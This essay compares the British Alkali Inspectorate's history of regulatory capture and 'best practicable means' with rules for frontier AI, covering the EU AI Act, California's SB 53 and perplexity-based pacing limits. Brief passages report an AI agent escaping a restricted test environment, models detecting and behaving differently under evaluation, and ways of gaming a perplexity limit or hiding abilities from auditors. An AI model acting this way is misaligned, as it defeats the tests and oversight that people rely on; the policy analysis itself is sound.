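Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Maurice Frankel made this case against the Inspectorate in a 1974 report for Social Audit, a group that investigated companies and public bodies. In a passage Pontin quotes, Frankel argued that manufacturers had little reason to fight the inspectors because the system suited them well. He wrote that industry "can install pollution control equipment virtually at its convenience".

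Critics could point first to how rarely the inspectors went to court. In 1888 they were responsible for 1,057 works and prosecuted two of them over emissions. A court fined Thomas Farmer & Co., of London's Victoria Docks, £20 for failing to use BPM at a manure plant. Joseph Fison & Co., of Bramford, paid £50 for letting too much acid gas escape from a sulphuric acid plant. Seven other cases were for failure to register. Prosecutions were still rare in May 1972, when the Environment Secretary said the Inspectorate had brought six for air pollution since June 1970 (Hansard (1972)).

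The timetable for improvements was usually negotiated. In 1962 Corfield said the Chief Inspector aimed to agree a programme with the cement companies for fitting efficient precipitators to every Thames-side kiln. Irving had asked the government to publish its timetable and explain any delays, but Corfield gave no dates. Residents could not check progress themselves. Three months later Corfield told Irving that it was "not the practice" to reveal emission tests from individual works, and offered only an average for Thames-side in the annual report (Hansard (1963)). Even in 1974 the government would only consider naming firms that the Inspectorate had successfully prosecuted (Hansard (1974)), and there were very few of those.

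The concern was much older than Social Audit. The royal commission of 1878 thought that avoiding prosecution had been sensible at first but had gone on for too long. The clearest sign from Smith's time that an inspector could be too accommodating came in February 1880, when Smith was prepared to let the Seaham Chemical Company keep working without enough condensing capacity, provided that a westerly wind was blowing its acid gas out to sea. His superiors at the Local Government Board overruled him within days.

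Defenders of the Inspectorate can reply that a prosecution meant persuasion had failed. The two firms in 1888 had ignored repeated warnings, while the average works was well within the legal limits. Fletcher said that inspectors visited a badly performing works at short intervals until it improved. Until 1893 the chief inspector could also fine offenders he did not take to court, so the number of court cases understates how often firms paid a penalty. The Environmental Chemistry Group adds that manufacturers co-operated once they saw that meeting the limit protected them from legal action by inspectors or anyone else. On that account the threat of prosecution was effective even though inspectors seldom prosecuted.

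The inspectorate was also small for its workload. In 1864, five inspectors supervised a single trade. By 1900 there were about a thousand large works to supervise, and Pontin puts the full-time staff at only about ten at the time of the Kent protests. Ashby and Anderson argued that inspectors had to balance the need for cement against the discomfort it caused. Pontin finds this too generous, because the inspectors of that period underestimated the public's anger and how justified it was.

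Local control might not have been tougher either. When St Helens council prosecuted a lead works in 1880 for releasing sulphuric acid and arsenic, its members were uncomfortable doing so and wanted an independent inspector to take over such cases. One councillor warned that "a mania against deleterious substances" would keep new manufacturers away.

Within weeks, Anthony Crosland, the Environment Secretary, responded to Frankel's report by saying he would ask the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution for an urgent review of air pollution control, to be finished in a year (Hansard (1974)). The commission published its report in January 1976, and six months later the government was still considering it (Hansard (1976)).

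### Telling capture from weakness

A low number of prosecutions cannot settle whether industry captured the inspectorate, because inspectors would also bring few cases if their powers were too weak or if firms could not afford the remedy. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a proven method existed, the firms could pay for it, and the law allowed inspectors to require it. If inspectors still held back, capture becomes a much better explanation. Their private advice to ministers is also useful evidence, because inspectors who lacked powers would presumably ask for more, whereas captured ones would tend to repeat the manufacturers' objections.

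By this test, St Helens is mostly not a case of capture. Sulphur recovery was expensive and unreliable, and Smith was demanding it from firms that were going bankrupt. Before 1881 the Alkali Acts did not require works to keep the two wastes apart. After that, inspectors still had to show whose waste was draining into the brook from heaps that were decades old and covered more than 50 hectares. Hawes also found that the Local Government Board disregarded Smith's opinions at crucial points. Smith himself raised the possibility of legal compulsion, which a captured inspector would be unlikely to do.

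The dispute over a resident inspector looks worse for the Inspectorate, which ended Ballard's posting even though it worked. But Gamble, the town's leading alkali manufacturer, had asked the royal commission for a resident inspector in 1878, while Fletcher thought the train from Liverpool made one unnecessary. The inspectors were evidently not taking instructions from Gamble. They saw themselves as teachers and disliked being used as police, even where policing got results. Fletcher's patience between 1884 and 1890 is more open to suspicion, although the trade was still in decline and the best recovery process was new.

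Cement is a stronger case for capture, at least by 1962. The long delay before 1935 is hard to judge without knowing when precipitators became reliable and affordable for cement kilns, and what the inspectors and manufacturers told each other about them. That uncertainty does not apply after 1935. By 1962 precipitation had been BPM for 27 years, and according to Irving the makers of the newest precipitators rated them at 99.9 per cent efficiency. In May 1962 Irving pointed out that Associated Portland Cement Manufacturers, the main company involved, had raised its earnings by £2 million in a year (Hansard (1962)). At about £100,000 each, that was enough to buy twenty precipitators. The minister who answered Irving admitted that some of the existing machinery was not as modern as he would have liked.

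Poor economics therefore cannot explain why a kiln was running without a precipitator, and the 1906 Act gave the inspectors a duty they could enforce. But they lacked political support for doing anything that reduced output. Pontin notes that many parts of Whitehall backed the cement industry because Britain needed cement for slum clearance and for rebuilding bombed towns. If industry had captured anyone, the evidence points at least as much to ministers as to the inspectors.

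The inspectors may have been pressing the companies hard in private. They had made 26 visits to north-west Kent by late July 1962 (Hansard (1962)), and the companies had installed eleven new precipitators since 1948. But residents could not find out, because the ministry would not release the results for each works. It offered them an average, which could improve even if the worst kiln did not.

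## How the precedent applies to rules for advanced AI

Writers on AI seldom mention the Alkali Acts and usually draw their historical examples from better-known industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent checks on the leading AI companies, uses the examples of medicines and aviation, where strict oversight often came only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) looks at genetic engineering, where scientists wrote containment rules and much of the field was following them before governments acted.

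The soda industry had no comparable disaster, and its attempt to regulate itself failed. American aviation in 1926 is a closer match, because industry leaders wanted federal safety rules and believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential without them. Neither work discusses soda, so the comparisons below are inferences from the history, not positions anyone has taken in the AI debate.

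### Who decides what good practice is

The nearest equivalent of BPM in AI law is the "state of the art", meaning the techniques the field accepts as good practice at a given time. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the phrase in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. A model is presumed to belong in the Act's strictest category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a model in that category must evaluate it by methods that reflect the state of the art. The AI Act does not specify what this involves in a particular case, just as the 1906 Act did not for "practicable".

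The detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it is obeying the Act, while one that doesn't has to show this some other way. The code therefore works rather like a presumptive limit, except that it sets out procedures instead of an emission figure, and the officials who enforce it did not write it.

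The Commission can also revise parts of the Act without a new statute, much as ministers could add processes to the alkali legislation by order. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies manage AI, approves of this flexibility but warns against "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees, documents and reviews without changing what it does. Lord Derby made a similar complaint about soda makers who owned towers but ran them badly. An inspector could catch those firms by testing the flue, but officials have less to test when they are checking a company's procedures.

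California leaves more to the companies. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. A large developer must explain how its framework takes account of recognised standards and best practice, but it chooses the safeguards itself. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. No rule sets a standard that a model must meet before release. The equivalent would have been for each soda works to write its own definition of BPM, with the inspector able to check only that the works kept to it. The frameworks are at least public, whereas in 1972 British ministers would not publish the inspectors' instructions on BPM.

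New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws of this type as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may soon go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, and kill switches. On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

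British safety law uses a related but stricter standard than BPM. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that this means weighing a risk against the cost of preventing it, and that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer facing prosecution also has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas an alkali inspector had to tell the owner in advance what to do.

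An ALARP duty for AI would make developers justify the safeguards they left out, which is attractive when they know more than the regulator. Its weakness is that weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefit requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is £1 billion and the developer plainly has to pay for the precaution. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is £1 million and the precaution looks grossly disproportionate. Nobody can yet say with confidence which estimate is closer for the most serious AI risks, so the dispute would shift from which precautions are practicable to whose risk estimate to use.

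### Putting a number on AI

AI law already uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had used less than this in a single training run, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. This does not necessarily exempt Anthropic, because SB 53 also counts later stages of training and covers any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. But as developers get more from each operation, a fixed amount of computation corresponds to a more capable model every year. The one-fifth grain limit lost its force in a similar way, because condensers improved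 while the figure stayed the same.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

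Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a passage of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. If the figure is a natural logarithm per token, a model at that level gives the correct next token a probability of about one half on average.

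Log-perplexity, like the concentration of a gas, depends on what one divides by. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 105 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.81 and 0.70. The second then appears to have reached Pachocki's window, while the first has some way to go. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so this is a real difficulty. Extra tokens lower the figure just as extra air drawn up a works' chimney lowers the concentration of gas, but here a lower figure brings a developer closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would largely remove the effect, much as the 1906 Act corrected gas volumes for temperature and pressure.

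Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes every limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler versions might escape them. Enforcing even a simple numerical limit might therefore require expert inspectors who can read a developer's training code and data and retrain a model to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

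The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149.

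The gap can last for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although a change in how the models split text may distort the comparison. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the effect using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

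In 1874 Parliament set a numerical limit for hydrogen chloride and required BPM for the other gases. A perplexity limit combined with a judgement about everything else would follow the same pattern, and Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" leaves room for it. But perplexity is less directly connected to harm. Hydrogen chloride itself killed the trees, so less of it in the air meant less damage, whereas perplexity is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is in turn a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

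The alkali inspectors demanded less pollution as technique improved. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, would instead loosen limits on AI as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This might partly answer Ogus's complaint that technical standards discourage research, because a company that wanted to build a stronger model would have a reason to pay for better safeguards. But it would have an equally strong reason to announce that the safeguards were ready, so someone independent would have to decide. OpenAI's plan does not specify who would check the limits, where the first one should be, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

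### Inspecting a model

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving such decisions to public officials, who would have continuing access to a company's information and wide discretion over what to require of it. The proposal is based on banking supervision, in which supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at any level and examine new products before launch. A law might forbid companies to train models above a certain amount of computation unless they accepted supervision. Officials would begin by spreading good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

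The early part of this programme is very close to what Smith and his inspectors did. The later part goes well beyond their powers, since an inspector could do little to control a works once it was open, other than prosecute and seek a modest fine.

Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to industry, especially if companies can pay much higher salaries, and suggests recruiting people who want to serve the public and to exercise real authority. That would help, but the Alkali Inspectorate's experience suggests that good recruits are not enough. The Thames-side inspectors may have been honest, but residents still could not see the results for the works next door. Publishing results for each company would let outsiders judge whether officials had good reason to be patient. Companies would object that some details help competitors or attackers, and Wills warns that a supervisor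 holding them would become a target for hackers. The safety results could still be public if the technical methods stayed secret.

Anthropic plans something like the resident inspector that St Helens wanted. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators from several outside organisations will work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI. Using several organisations should make it less likely that one evaluator's close relationship with the company determines the result. But the company is inviting these evaluators in, while the alkali inspectors had a legal right to enter at any hour. California's approach is also voluntary so far. Moses explains that its law SB 813 creates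 auditors with state credentials but does not oblige any developer to use them.

Access to an AI model is not enough to interpret a test result, because the model may itself respond to signs of a test. Under the Alkali Act, the manager of a works could behave better when he expected a visit, which is why Fletcher's sealed aspirator was valuable, but measuring the hydrogen chloride did not change it. Pachocki, in the post that Davidmanheim quotes, expects models to become still more aware of evaluation. If a model can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

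Records of ordinary AI use would be the closest equivalent to the alkali inspectors' aspirator. Supervisors with continuing access could examine them. Wills also wants officials to monitor how developers use AI in their own work, which the public does not see. An occasional visitor could not gather the same evidence, and this is a better argument for supervision than the general claim that AI changes quickly.

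### Pontin's four conditions

Pontin thinks the alkali inspectors' success depended on prosperous firms, well-disposed leaders, expert regulators and trusting superiors. He admits that this is a crude checklist, but it can be applied to AI.

The leading AI companies can hire people whom governments cannot afford, but slowing down puts them at a disadvantage to their competitors. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The 1863 Act gave similar protection to soda makers who had already paid for towers, because it put the same burden on their competitors.

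Some AI leaders sound well disposed. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The alkali makers also supported regulation publicly while bargaining hard over its terms. Their later conduct in St Helens is a better test of their good will, since they stopped draining acid into the brook only while they could sell it.

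AI regulators differ most from Smith in expertise. His inspectors could often teach an owner how to run his own plant. Wills recommends supervision for AI partly because companies know more than the government does, and cites aviation and nuclear power as industries where supervision has worked despite that gap. AI supervisors would therefore start in a position closer to the Inspectorate's in its last decades, when industry had caught up with the inspectors and did the research, and when critics most often accused the Inspectorate of serving industry.

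A state inspector could have the governor's full confidence and still face opposition from the federal government. Newsom has asked for stronger oversight in California, but Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. Smith had trouble with the Treasury over money, but no other government was trying to strike down the Alkali Acts.

Pontin also insists that these conditions mattered because nuisance law applied at the same time. A soda maker who ignored the inspector might still lose to a neighbour in court. According to Winshell, legislators gave up liability provisions in SB 53 to get it passed, so the law adds less of that pressure than it might have. SB 813 preserves some of the pressure. An audit under that law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability, whereas the Chief Inspector's certificate under the 1906 Act could protect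 a works completely from one type of claim. People harmed by AI may still face the same problem as in St Helens of proving whose product did the damage.

### When there is no proven remedy

Gossage patented his tower 27 years before Parliament required soda works to condense their gas. AI developers have no safeguard as well tested as the tower was by then. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, so his limit would depend on something not yet invented. Cement is therefore probably a better precedent for frontier AI than soda. Inspectors of cement works began without a good method, and the kilns ran for 54 years before the electrical precipitator became BPM.

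Acid gas did mostly local damage, and money could compensate for much of it. The harm also fell roughly in proportion to the gas released, so a works that caught 98 per cent of its gas prevented most of the harm. Some AI harms are similar, and a duty to use the best practicable safeguards might suit them well, but it suits the worst cases much less. If a safeguard blocks 98 out of 100 attempts to get help with building a biological weapon, two attempts succeed, and one could be enough for someone to build the weapon. Wills mentions weapons development among the risks that ordinary liability would struggle to address.

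BPM also let production continue when the available methods were poor. The owner had to do what he could with them, and the neighbours put up with the result. The same duty could allow a frontier AI company to release a dangerous model because nobody knew how to make it safer. The pacing proposals would make the company wait. Anthropic has already waited on a small scale. According to Landymore, it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

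The alkali regime had ways of stopping production that were separate from the duty to use the best practicable means (BPM). An injunction closed the St Helens copper works in 1865, and a new soda works could not register, and so could not open, without the equipment the Chief Inspector required. A rule that a developer must have certain safeguards before it trains or releases a model would resemble the registration requirement more than the BPM duty.

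Even then, pausing AI development would differ from shutting down a kiln. A kiln that stops for six weeks produces no dust, and its owner cannot make up the lost output in a day. The alkali inspectors never had to regulate what a manufacturer learned while his furnaces were shut down. Larsen and colleagues point out that an AI company under a perplexity limit could continue to improve its training methods without using them. If the limit rose or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the delay would allow more time for safety work, but they would like it to cover research into better training methods as well.
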